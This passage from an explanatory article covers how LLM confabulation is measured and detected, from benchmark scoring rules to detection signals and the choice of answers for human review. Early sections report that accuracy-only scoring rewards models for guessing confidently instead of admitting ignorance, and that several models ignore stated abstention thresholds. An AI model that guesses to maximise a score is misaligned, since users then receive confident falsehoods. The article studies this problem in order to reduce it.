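The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from regularities, but it can't work out a birthday it has never seen from other people's birthdays. In a simplified setting, the error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence it learned from was true. Confabulation isn't inevitable in a finished product, though, because later training can teach the model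 to say "I don't know".

The second part explains why later training hasn't fully done so. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess can only help. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but under its instructions an abstention could still score below a fair answer containing a hallucination. Developers who use such scores to choose models and training methods will tend to choose ones that guess.

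The proposed remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. The test sets a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1, 75% means 3 and 90% means 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.) The scores of the two systems above change as follows:

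| Confidence threshold | Penalty per error | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 70 | 54 |
| 50% | 1 | 40 | 48 |
| 75% | 3 | −20 | 36 |
| 90% | 9 | −200 | 0 |

A system that abstained on every question would score 0 in every row. A leads at thresholds below 40% and B leads above it. If the two systems know the same things, B would have correctly answered 40% of the questions on which it abstained, so guessing would have raised its score at any threshold below 40%.

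Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave four leading models of late 2025 the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, the model generated two answers, checked whether they agreed, and abstained if they did not. When the prompt did not state a scoring rule, the safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% of all questions to 9%, but also cut its accuracy from 71% to 61%. Accuracy fell for the other three models too, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the safeguard. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero.

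The result at zero penalty is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers changed the safeguard for that case. Abstaining could not help, so the model chose the better of its two answers instead.

### Does stating the penalty work?

Kalai and colleagues make a good case that accuracy rewards guessing. How much confabulation this incentive causes is less clear, because their experiment compared ways of scoring existing models and did not train new ones under a different scoring rule. Even if developers adopted such a rule, models would have to follow it, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed.

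The four models in the 2026 study abstained more when the threshold was higher. But without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. They didn't raise their standards for answering enough. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found something similar in Gemma 27B, an open model from Google. With no stated threshold, it generally answered unless its confidence was below about 39%. It abstained more when the researchers stated a higher threshold.

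Moon's results for smaller models are much less encouraging. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 500 short factual questions. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% barely changed abstention, which fell by less than one percentage point when it should have risen.

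Poor self-knowledge doesn't fully explain this. In another test, Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. They still barely followed the rule, averaging 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means following it exactly. Some larger models did better when given the probability, but raising the threshold still had little effect on whether they answered questions on their own.

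Training didn't easily fix the problem either. Moon trained one model on thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tried it at others. The model answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 30% but 31% at 50%, although a stricter threshold should never lead to more answers. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions it answered at a 75% threshold from 1% to over 93%. Training on four thresholds made the model's behaviour more orderly, but it remained just as sensitive to the added instruction.

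Instead of relying on the model to apply the threshold, a developer can use a separate program. The program uses previously labelled examples to estimate the probability that each answer is correct, and withholds the answer if that probability is below the threshold. Moon found a clear benefit at a 50% threshold, but it depended on suitable labels. At a 75% threshold, a program calibrated on one set of trivia questions and applied to another did worse than withholding every answer.

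There are also objections to the scoring rule. Users rarely state a confidence threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that follows one in a test may still guess in ordinary use. The right penalty for a wrong answer also varies, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than overstating how many people a lift can carry. The categories of right, wrong and abstained leave no obvious place for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1912, but check".

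The researchers argue that scoring by accuracy will reward guessing on questions with no available answer, such as the birthday of someone who has never published it, however good the model becomes. This is their reply to people who expect the problem to shrink as web search and better models push accuracy towards 100%. Their argument seems right, although a company whose customers rarely ask unanswerable questions would gain more from better search than from a new scoring rule.

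### What the main benchmarks count

Factuality benchmarks differ in their tasks and in what counts as one error. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) describes several of the best known, and most of the table below draws on it.

| Benchmark | Task | What the grader judges |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Answer short factual questions | Each answer, as right, wrong or not attempted |
| TruthfulQA | Answer questions chosen to elicit common misconceptions | Each answer |
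| FActScore | Write long factual passages | Each separate fact, against a knowledge source |
| LongFact with SAFE | Answer open-ended prompts at length | Each separate fact, using a search tool |
| RAGTruth | Answer or summarise from supplied documents | The whole response and the individual words |

In SAFE, the grader searches whether or not the model can. A grader with full access to the web may check answers that a model gave from memory.

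According to *Mycelium* (2026), scores from different benchmarks are directly comparable only if the benchmarks are similar enough in features such as the definition of an error, the unit judged and the mix of examples. Some benchmarks collect errors that arose naturally, while others use errors that were provoked or written by hand. A rate based on provoked errors is a poor guide to how often errors occur in ordinary use.

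SimpleQA has the advantage of recording abstentions. The 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues reports each model's average score with and without a one-point penalty for wrong answers, and the difference between the two scores is the share of wrong answers. The figures below are these differences, and may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

| Model | Right, of all 4,326 questions | Wrong, of all | Abstained, of all | Wrong, of attempted |
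|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% |

The researchers used each model's default settings, but the main text does not specify whether web search was on. The scores suggest that the models answered mostly from memory, since, according to OpenAI's 2025 post, some models already reached nearly 100% on SimpleQA, presumably by searching. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy, but it gave far fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 or Grok 4 because it declined to answer a third of the questions.

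All four models are at least a year old, so the table is a better guide to how rankings depend on the denominator than to what current models know. The questions also ask about obscure facts, such as the years in which Santa Anna was vice president, so a company can't use these figures to predict how often its assistant will misstate the returns policy.

### Why one try per question is not enough

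Most benchmark scores come from asking each question once. Two models can each score 97% even if one always fails the same 3% of questions and the other has a 3% chance of failing any question on each try. If both models answer every question four times, the first will get all four tries right on 97% of questions and the second on only about 89% (0.97⁴). Engineers can list the first model's failures and work on them, but the second model can fail on any question, including ones it has already passed.

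In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, published a benchmark designed to reveal this kind of unreliability. It has 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each made up of an original question and close variants. The researchers tested 18 models without external tools and compared three measures:

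- Pass@1 is the share of single tries that succeed. The five best models scored 96% to 98%.
- Family pass@4 gives credit for at least one success in four tries within a family. All five scored 100%.
- Family pass^4 requires consistent success across repeated tries and variants. The five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

The best models could therefore solve every kind of question in the test, but not every time. Across all 18 models, the gap between the last two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Visual perception problems caused 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text and symbols.

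The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had failed it in four tries, so these figures are not error rates for everyday questions. Many of the benchmark's tasks also test perception or instruction following, and mistakes on these count as confabulation only under a broad definition like NIST's. The drop from one measure to another generalizes best, because both measures use the same questions.

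*EarthRecord* (2026) found a similar pattern in some of the latest models. Each model ran three times on 226 questions about changes in satellite imagery. The last column is the average accuracy of a single run, calculated from the full counts.

| Model | Right all three times | Right once or twice | Never right | Average run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 193 | 13 | 20 | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 183 | 28 | 15 | 87% |
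| GPT-6.1 Sol | 184 | 11 | 31 | 84% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42 | 100 | 84 | 40% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores three points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on an average run, but the two models answer nearly the same share of questions correctly every time. Repeated runs can also reveal a difference that one run leaves in doubt. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026), the first-run scores of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol on 25 engineering problems were too close to separate with confidence. Astra solved all 25 problems in all three runs, while Sol solved only 16 of them in all three.

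Reviewing four answers to each of 100 questions produces 400 labels, but reviewing one answer to each of 400 questions shows more about how the assistant handles the full range of customers' requests. A team that can review only a few answers might repeat just a random subset of the questions, which would be enough to show roughly how much the assistant's answers vary.

### Whether existing tests capture confabulation

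A test can have a clear denominator and still count the wrong thing. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. More than half had a contested definition of what they were meant to measure, or no definition. Slightly less than half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it.

Kim and colleagues, whose literature survey also found a lack of agreed definitions, tested what happens when researchers combine different kinds of error. They asked two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, to answer factual questions from memory. For each question that a model initially got wrong, they tried ten rephrasings. They classed errors that at least one rephrasing corrected as "semantic illusions", and confident errors that none corrected as confabulations, in their narrow sense of the word.

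| Share of questions initially failed | Models told only to answer | Some prompts also invited "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation, in the narrow sense | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

Inviting the models to admit ignorance moved most of the narrow confabulations into the last row, so a test's instructions can largely determine how much confabulation it finds. But the change overstates how often the models would decline in practice, because a question that no version could correct went into the last row if the model expressed uncertainty even once.

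The researchers also ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on the same errors. Seven of the detectors relied on estimates of uncertainty, and on average these gave their highest hallucination scores to answers that already admitted doubt. When the prompts invited "I don't know", the detectors missed about half of the remaining narrow confabulations, compared with 36% of semantic illusions. A detector can therefore score well by flagging answers that already admit doubt, while missing many of the ones that would mislead a user. Results varied widely between detectors, however.

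Without the invitation, the methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 4% of the narrow confabulations. Methods that brought in outside information corrected about 20% of the narrow confabulations they detected. A single error rate would hide the difference between the two kinds of error, which matters to engineers deciding whether to rewrite a prompt or supply a missing document.

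Kim and colleagues recommend reporting the three groups separately. This is good advice for anyone testing a detector, but sorting every error in a large audit would take about ten extra answers per question. A team can get much of the benefit by always recording abstentions separately from errors and rephrasing only the questions whose answers reviewers marked wrong. The study covers only two small models and short questions with known answers, so the proportions could be quite different for a current assistant that reads company documents.

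## Signals that an answer may be confabulated

Staff can review 500 of the assistant's 100,000 monthly answers, so a program has to rank all 100,000 first. It ranks them using warning signals, which fall into five main families. The families differ in how much access to the model they need and in which errors they miss.

| Signal | What it needs | What it computes | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
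| Token probabilities | The probabilities the model gave to each word or word fragment | How undecided the model was as it wrote | Falsehoods written without hesitation |
| Stated confidence | One more question to the model | The model's own rating of its answer | Errors that the model rates highly |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Several more answers to the same question | How much the answers differ in meaning | A falsehood repeated every time |
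| Checks against sources | A reliable document that covers the claim | Whether the document supports the claim | Errors in the document, and claims it doesn't cover |
| Activation classifiers | The model's internal numbers and many labelled answers | A learned probability of error | Errors on tasks unlike the training examples |

Researchers usually grade a signal by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the signal gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, so when errors are rare, even a signal with a respectable AUROC can give reviewers mostly false alarms.

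### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose the assistant has written "the refund will reach your card within" and gives "10" a probability of 0.6, "5" a probability of 0.3 and "7" a probability of 0.1. The entropy of these probabilities measures how undecided the model is:

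H = −Σ p ln p = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If "10" had a probability of 0.9 and the other two had 0.05 each, the entropy would be only 0.39 nats.

These numbers take almost no extra computation because the model already computes the probabilities, but the operator needs access to them. If a commercial service hides them, a team can run the text through a separate open model and use that model's entropies. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, warn that this measures the second model's uncertainty about the text, which can differ from the first model's.

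The program must then combine an answer's token entropies into one score. A plain average can hide the problem, since only one token in a 30-token sentence may be doubtful, such as a number of days. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that uses both the mean and the highest entropy. The program first collects token entropies from answers known to be sound. For a new answer, it finds the share of those reference values below the answer's mean entropy and the share below its highest entropy. The score is the square root of the product of the two shares. If the mean exceeds 80% of the reference values and the highest entropy exceeds 99%, the score is √(0.80 × 0.99), or about 0.89.

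The researchers tested this method on eight sets of questions with ten models, including GPT-4.1 and open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. It beat the other methods that use a single answer and black-box access, and was statistically indistinguishable from methods that generate several answers. A team that can see token probabilities may therefore get much of the benefit of repeated sampling from a single answer. The reference answers don't strictly need labels, because if 2% of the reference tokens come from confabulated answers, they can shift the reference curve by at most two percentage points. The mathematical guarantees are weaker than they look because they assume that the entropies of successive tokens are independent, which isn't quite true of real text.

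Entropy also rises when a model could say the same thing in two ways. If an assistant gives similar probabilities to "within 10 working days" and "in about two weeks", the uncertainty may be only about the phrasing. Entropy can also be low when the answer is wrong, which is a more serious problem. If the assistant gives the wrong figure a probability of 0.99, entropy at that point is close to zero.

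### Stated confidence

A program can also ask the model to rate its own confidence. In the version Cherif (2026) tested in *HalluScan*, the model rates each claim in its answer from 1 to 10 and justifies the rating. The warning score is one minus a tenth of the average rating, so ratings of 9, 9 and 3 give a score of 0.3. This works with any model that can follow the instruction. In a variant called P(True), the program shows the model the question and its answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probability the model gives to the word "True". This variant requires one more pass through the model and access to its probabilities.

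*HalluScan*, published in May 2026, compared six signals on 600 answers from four small open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters: two versions of Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and StableLM2. Self-rating scored highest, with an AUROC of 0.688, compared with 0.638 for a simple measure of agreement among five answers. But when Cherif averaged over separate combinations of model and question set, agreement scored higher than self-rating, and the difference was not statistically significant.

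The mix of questions also helps explain the 0.688. The models got 93% of one question set wrong, 74% of a set of real search queries, and only 2.5% of a third set, so a signal can have a good pooled score partly because it distinguishes the sets. On the search queries alone, self-rating scored only 0.555.

Answers that a model rates 9 out of 10 may not be right 90% of the time. Expected calibration error measures this gap. It groups answers by stated confidence, compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and averages the differences. In *HalluScan*, self-rating had an error of 0.39, or 39 percentage points, even though it ranked answers best. Pesaranghader and Li recommend the measure as a remedy for confident mistakes, but it requires labelled answers and can only show that a model is overconfident in general, not which confident answers are wrong.

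Kim and colleagues found that signals based on a model's stated certainty were the worst of the uncertainty signals at detecting errors that the model confidently repeated under every rephrasing.

### Semantic entropy

A model that invents an answer will often invent a different one next time. Agreement signals exploit this by asking the same question repeatedly. The difficulty is deciding when two differently worded answers agree, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed the best-known solution. It has four steps:

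1. Sample several answers to the question, with enough randomness for them to vary. The researchers used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true as an answer to that question. A language model judges this in both directions. It needs to compare a new answer with only one member of each existing group, and if none matches, the answer starts a group of its own.
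3. Find each group's share of the answers. When token probabilities are available, the program can add up the probabilities of the answers in each group instead of counting them.
4. Compute the entropy of the shares, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of one group.

Suppose a program queries the assistant ten times about how long a refund takes. Six answers give 10 working days, worded differently, three give 5 and one gives 7. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

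| Group | Share (p) | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 working days | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 5 working days | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 7 working days | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Semantic entropy | | 0.90 nats |

The entropy is calculated as it was for the single token earlier, but it now measures uncertainty about meaning, so six different phrasings of "10 working days" no longer raise it. If all ten answers agree, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0. If all ten differ in meaning, the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30.

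The score applies to the question and doesn't identify which group of answers is correct, so a reviewer still has to check. The company's policy is 10 working days, so a customer who received the majority answer got correct information despite the warning.

Requiring entailment in both directions sometimes causes false alarms because it separates vague answers from specific ones. When asked about the launch of a television service, one model in the 2024 study generated "in 1998" in one sample and "on 1 October 1998" in others. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method treated the two as different answers and flagged a correct answer.

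Long answers are harder to check, because a second attempt at a paragraph may cover different facts without contradicting the first. The researchers therefore had a program split the text into claims and write questions that each claim would answer. The original model answered every question three times, and the program computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim, then averaged over the questions. A reply with 11 claims and two questions per claim requires 66 extra answers, whose meanings must then be compared, and few companies would want to do that for 100,000 replies a month.

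In the study, published in *Nature* in June 2024, semantic entropy performed best of the methods compared. Its AUROC averaged 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over the exact wording, and 0.687 for a classifier that used the model's internal activations. The models were versions of Llama 2 Chat, Falcon and Mistral with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The counting version of semantic entropy also performed best overall in a separate test on 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4.

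All these models are now old. The researchers also withheld the background passages that came with some questions, because models given the passages made too few mistakes to study. The results therefore concern answers from memory, and an assistant that answers from a supplied document, such as a returns policy, may fail in different ways.

### Falsehoods that the model repeats

If the assistant wrongly says "5 working days" in all ten samples, the semantic entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues' narrow definition of confabulation excludes such errors, but NIST's includes them.

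How much this matters depends on the model. In *Confidently Wrong* (July 2026), Wang gave three open models extracts from company filings and asked them to calculate figures such as percentage changes. Each model answered about 6,100 questions from the FinQA dataset. Wang then sampled eight more answers to every question a model got wrong and to a random selection of those it got right. In the table, an answer is unanimous if all eight new answers agreed with the original, and the results are weighted to represent the full set of questions.

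| Model | Wrong, of all answers | Wrong, of unanimous answers | Unanimous, of all errors | AUROC of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 23% | 62% | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32% | about 20% | 44% | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 15% | 13% | 0.82 |

When Qwen3-8B was wrong, its repeated answers usually all agreed, so a team that reviewed only its inconsistent answers would miss more than half of its errors. The same policy would miss about one in eight of Llama's errors. Llama was the least accurate of the three models, but checking for agreement worked best on it.

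In *HalluScan*, semantic entropy tended to be slightly higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, because the small models often converged on the same misconception when they were wrong and varied more when they were right. Cherif reversed the score, but its AUROC was still only 0.527, barely better than guessing, and a team without labels could not have known to reverse it. The result doesn't overturn the 2024 findings, since it comes from small models, five samples per question and a question set designed to elicit misconceptions. It shows that the direction of a signal is worth checking on a new system before relying on it.

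One false claim can also lead to others within a long answer. An assistant that invents a court case may go on to invent a judge, a date and a ruling to match. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied such runs of false claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on the false claims that directly followed the first than on the first itself. Chakrabarti attributes this to the model treating the first falsehood as part of the text it must continue. The model's uncertainty about the next token jumps at the first false claim but falls back by half within one token.

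Across the four models, follow-on claims outnumbered first ones by nearly four to one (10,900 to 2,858). The ratio was six to one for the smallest model, which raised the overall figure considerably, and just over two to one for the 8-billion-parameter model. An AI system with web search supplied the labels, and the study did not test how well semantic entropy separates follow-on errors from true claims, so the drop in score doesn't show how many errors would be missed. Still, it suggests that reviewers who find a false claim should also check what comes next in the answer, even if the scores there look safe.

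### Checks against sources

Comparing an answer with a document doesn't depend on the model's uncertainty. The program splits the answer into claims, finds the most relevant passage for each one, and uses an entailment model to estimate the probability that the passage supports the claim. If the figure in the policy is 10 working days, "5 working days" should get a low probability even if the assistant gives that answer every time. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues found that methods using outside information detected repeated errors at about the same rate as errors that a rephrasing could correct.

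The warning score depends heavily on how the program combines the probabilities of individual claims. Suppose ten claims each have a 95% chance of being supported and an eleventh, the invented court case, has 5%. The average is 87%, which gives a warning score of 0.13. An answer with 11 mildly uncertain claims, at 85% each, scores 0.15 and so ranks as more dangerous. Using the lowest probability in each answer would rank the answer with the invented case first, although it would also penalise long answers.

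Outdated or incomplete documents can cause errors in these checks, as they do in human review, and the program can also retrieve the wrong passage. In *HalluScan*, a checker that searched for evidence on Wikipedia and elsewhere found almost no support for any answer, right or wrong. Its AUROC was 0.454, even after Cherif reversed its score. A simpler entailment check reached 0.584 without needing more answers from the language model.

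Long technical documents are even harder to check. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to insert false claims about conference papers into scientists' reviews of them. They then tested whether four ready-made source checkers could tell the altered reviews from the originals. On whole reviews, none had a correlation with the truth above 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best reached 0.26 on single sentences. GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, scored 0.21 on whole reviews and 0.56 on sentences, which is a good reason to check claims one at a time.

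Training made more difference than model size. After Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on their altered reviews, it reached 0.81 on whole reviews and 0.87 on sentences. A 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, trained the same way, also comfortably beat GPT-5.2. However, a language model planted the errors used in these tests, and planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

### Classifiers that read internal activations

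As a language model processes text, it represents each token at each layer as a long list of numbers, called activations. A classifier can learn which patterns in them tend to accompany errors. Wang's version takes the activations from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, averages them over the tokens of the answer, and computes

probability of being right = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the averaged list, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training finds the weights that best separate answers labelled right from answers labelled wrong. Scoring an answer then takes one multiplication and one addition for each of about 4,000 numbers, which is far less computation than generating another answer.

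The classifier was most useful where agreement between answers fails to reveal errors. Among unanimous answers to the FinQA questions, its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.77, while the best signal from token probabilities or P(True) reached 0.55 to 0.62. Its advantage was largest when the model had picked the right figures but miscalculated, or had reported a rise as a fall. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern on general knowledge questions. Of the uncertainty signals they compared, those based on internal activations were best at detecting errors that no rephrasing could correct.

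Chance is too low a baseline for these scores, though. Wang trained the same kind of classifier on the activations of an untrained network with random weights, and it still reached about 0.63 by picking up surface features of the text. The 0.70 for Llama is only a modest improvement on that.

The gains for reviewers were modest but useful. Reading the 20% of Qwen3-8B's answers that the classifier ranked as most suspicious would uncover 45% of the model's errors, compared with 37% using P(True) and 20% using random selection. On Llama, the classifier did no better than a combination of the signals that are easier to compute. When Wang instead read the activations just before the model began its answer, most of the advantage on unanimous answers remained, so a system could in principle look up more information or decline to answer before it makes a mistake.

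Many companies will not be able to use this method, because it requires labels from their own task and access to the model's activations, which in practice means running the model themselves. When a classifier was trained on either FinQA or a second set of financial questions and tested on the other, its AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, and it usually did worse than the simpler signals. Wang could grade thousands of numerical answers automatically, and 30–40% were wrong. But staff who review 500 random answers a month will find only about 10 confabulations, which is very little to train on. Active learning can supply more, and a classifier like this one can then serve as the surrogate model that helps choose the next batch.

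### Why rarity matters

The usefulness of a flag depends on its precision, the share of flagged answers that really are confabulated. If a detector catches a share d of confabulations and wrongly flags a share f of sound answers, and if r is the confabulation rate, then

precision = d × r ÷ (d × r + f × (1 − r))

When r is small, the false-alarm rate f dominates, because there are so many sound answers to flag by mistake.

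*HalluPeer* illustrates this effect with two detectors. In addition to planting errors, Lin and colleagues had two experts read 1,161 real conference reviews, and the experts found a false claim about the reviewed paper in 20 of them. That rate, 1.7%, is close to the 2% assumed for the company's assistant. The trained Qwen3-32B detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged 22.1% of the sound reviews. Claude Opus 4.7, given only instructions, caught 85% and wrongly flagged 0.3%. Applied to the month's 100,000 answers, those rates would give the following results.

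| | Trained Qwen3-32B | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulations flagged, of 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,700 |
| Sound answers flagged, of 98,000 | 21,658 | 294 |
| All flagged answers | 23,658 | 1,994 |
| Precision | 8% | 85% |
| Confabulations in 500 random flags | about 42 | about 426 |

The detector that misses no confabulations is a much worse guide than the other detector for a team that can review only 500 answers, though it still finds about four times as many confabulations as random review. Lin and colleagues suggest using it as a first screen, with a person or a stronger model making the final decision. That makes sense if the second stage can handle nearly 24,000 answers.

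Precision changes quickly with the confabulation rate, even if the detectors stay the same.

| Confabulation rate | Precision of trained Qwen3-32B | Precision of Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53% | 99% |
| 2% | 8% | 85% |
| 0.2% | 1% | 36% |

A detector's precision falls when errors are rarer, so results from benchmarks full of errors can mislead. On a roughly equal mix of altered and original reviews, a Qwen3-32B detector with the same training had a precision of 87%. On the real reviews, only 20 of its 272 flags (7%) were correct. Wang's results would also shrink. When reviewers read the most suspicious 20% of Qwen3-8B's answers, about two-thirds of those answers are wrong, but that share depends on 30% of all its answers being wrong. If only 2% were confabulated, the same rates of detection and false alarms would bring the share down to about 9%.

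The detection rates for real reviews are based on only 20 cases. Catching 20 out of 20 is consistent with a true rate as low as about 83%, and catching 17 out of 20 is consistent with anything from about 62% to 97%. The low false-alarm rate is also uncertain, since it comes from about three reviews. If the true false-alarm rate were 0.8%, just outside the range consistent with the data, Claude's precision on the assistant's answers would fall from 85% to 68%. The 20 errors were in reviews of scientific papers submitted to a conference, so the rates may not apply to a shop's customer service.

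A company can check a detector's precision on its own answers with fairly little reviewing. If reviewers read 100 randomly chosen flagged answers and find that 85 are confabulated, the true precision is probably within about seven percentage points of 85%. Measuring the share of confabulations that the detector catches takes much more work, because reviewers also have to search the answers it didn't flag.

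## Choosing which outputs to review

The simplest selection rule is to rank the month's 100,000 answers by their warning signals and review the top 50. But those 50 may be near copies of one error, and this rule never selects confabulations that the signals miss. Researchers have proposed many other rules, though mostly for training classifiers.

### The standard rules

Most selection rules work from a surrogate model's predictions. Suppose a surrogate model predicts how a reviewer will label two claims:

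| Claim about | Supported | Contradicted | Unverifiable | Highest probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Warranty length | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.99 |

Under the least-confidence rule, the program selects the claim whose most probable label has the lowest probability, in this case the refund time. Under the entropy rule, it applies the formula used for tokens to each claim's three probabilities and selects the warranty length. With only two labels, confabulated or sound, the program selects the same answer under either rule, the one whose predicted chance of confabulation is closest to 50%.

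Committee disagreement compares the predictions of several surrogate models. Suppose three models give one answer a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being confabulated, and all three give another answer 50%. The average is 50% for both answers, so least confidence scores them the same. BALD, a common measure of disagreement, is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. It is about 0.25 for the first answer and 0 for the second. The second may be a truly ambiguous case, like the opened headphones, where more labels won't improve the prediction. In practice, BALD usually needs only one neural network, which makes a different prediction each time the program randomly switches off some of its parts.

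Diversity rules spread the reviews across the pool. The Core-Set method represents each answer as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar answers lie close together. It then repeatedly selects the answer farthest from the nearest answer already labelled or selected. This spares reviewers from reading 50 versions of the same reply, but the selection doesn't depend on how likely an answer is to be wrong.

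### Searching for failures instead of training a classifier

Active search is the task of finding as many members of a rare class as possible. *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (2020) defines the value of a set of labels as the number of target items in it. The corresponding selection rule, "most-likely positive", picks the items with the highest predicted probability of belonging to the class.

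Uncertainty sampling instead favours answers whose predicted chance of being confabulated is near 50%, which improve the surrogate model more but include fewer confabulations. The choice between the rules matters less at the beginning. When confabulation is rare and labels are few, the surrogate model may not give any answer more than a 30% chance. The answers closest to 50% are then also the most probable confabulations, so both rules select the same batch. This may help explain why *Transfer and Active Learning for Dissonance Detection* (2023) found that choosing the most probable members of a rare class overlapped heavily with a more elaborate rule.

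A search for the most probable failures also tends to find the same kind repeatedly. Engineers who already have nine examples of a model inventing a return deadline gain little from a tenth. *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (2022) gives less credit for each additional find in the same class, so a new kind of failure counts for more than another familiar one.

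An early attempt to apply active learning to hallucination ran into this problem. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Diversity-Aware Active Learning for Text Summarization*, wanted to train small models to write more faithful summaries with few human corrections. They scored each summary with three automatic detectors. One looked for wrong people, places and actions, another for statements linked in the wrong way, and the third for information missing from the source. A greedy version of their method selected the summaries with the worst combined score. The full version used

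selection score = λ × diversity − (1 − λ) × faithfulness

Faithfulness is the combined detector score. Diversity measures how much a summary's pattern of three scores differs from the patterns of summaries already labelled. The researchers set λ to 0.33 after trying several values, so the search gave more weight to finding bad summaries than to finding different ones.

The study tested three models on three collections of news articles. With Flan-T5 Base on the Gigaword collection, greedy selection produced less faithful summaries than random selection according to all three detectors. The diversity-aware version beat both methods on every detector in all nine pairings of model and collection. However, the same detectors selected the training examples and graded the final summaries, so the models may partly have learned to score well on them rather than to summarize faithfully. The study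 also used existing reference summaries in place of human corrections. It is better evidence for adding variety to a search than for how much confabulation the method would remove from a current system.

### Failures unlike those already found

Reviewing a variety of known failures doesn't help much in finding a kind that nobody has seen. A surrogate model trained only on errors about returns may rate wrong answers about warranties as correct with high confidence, and uncertainty sampling would then skip them.

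Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, created a similar problem on purpose. They trained a classifier to find hate speech against religious groups in a collection of social media comments, 1.34% of which contained it. The classifier started with 50 examples of this hate speech, all aimed at Muslims, and 50 other comments. The program then selected more comments for labelling in batches of 100. The researchers ran each method 25 times and measured how well the final classifier recognised hate speech against other religions in a separate test set.

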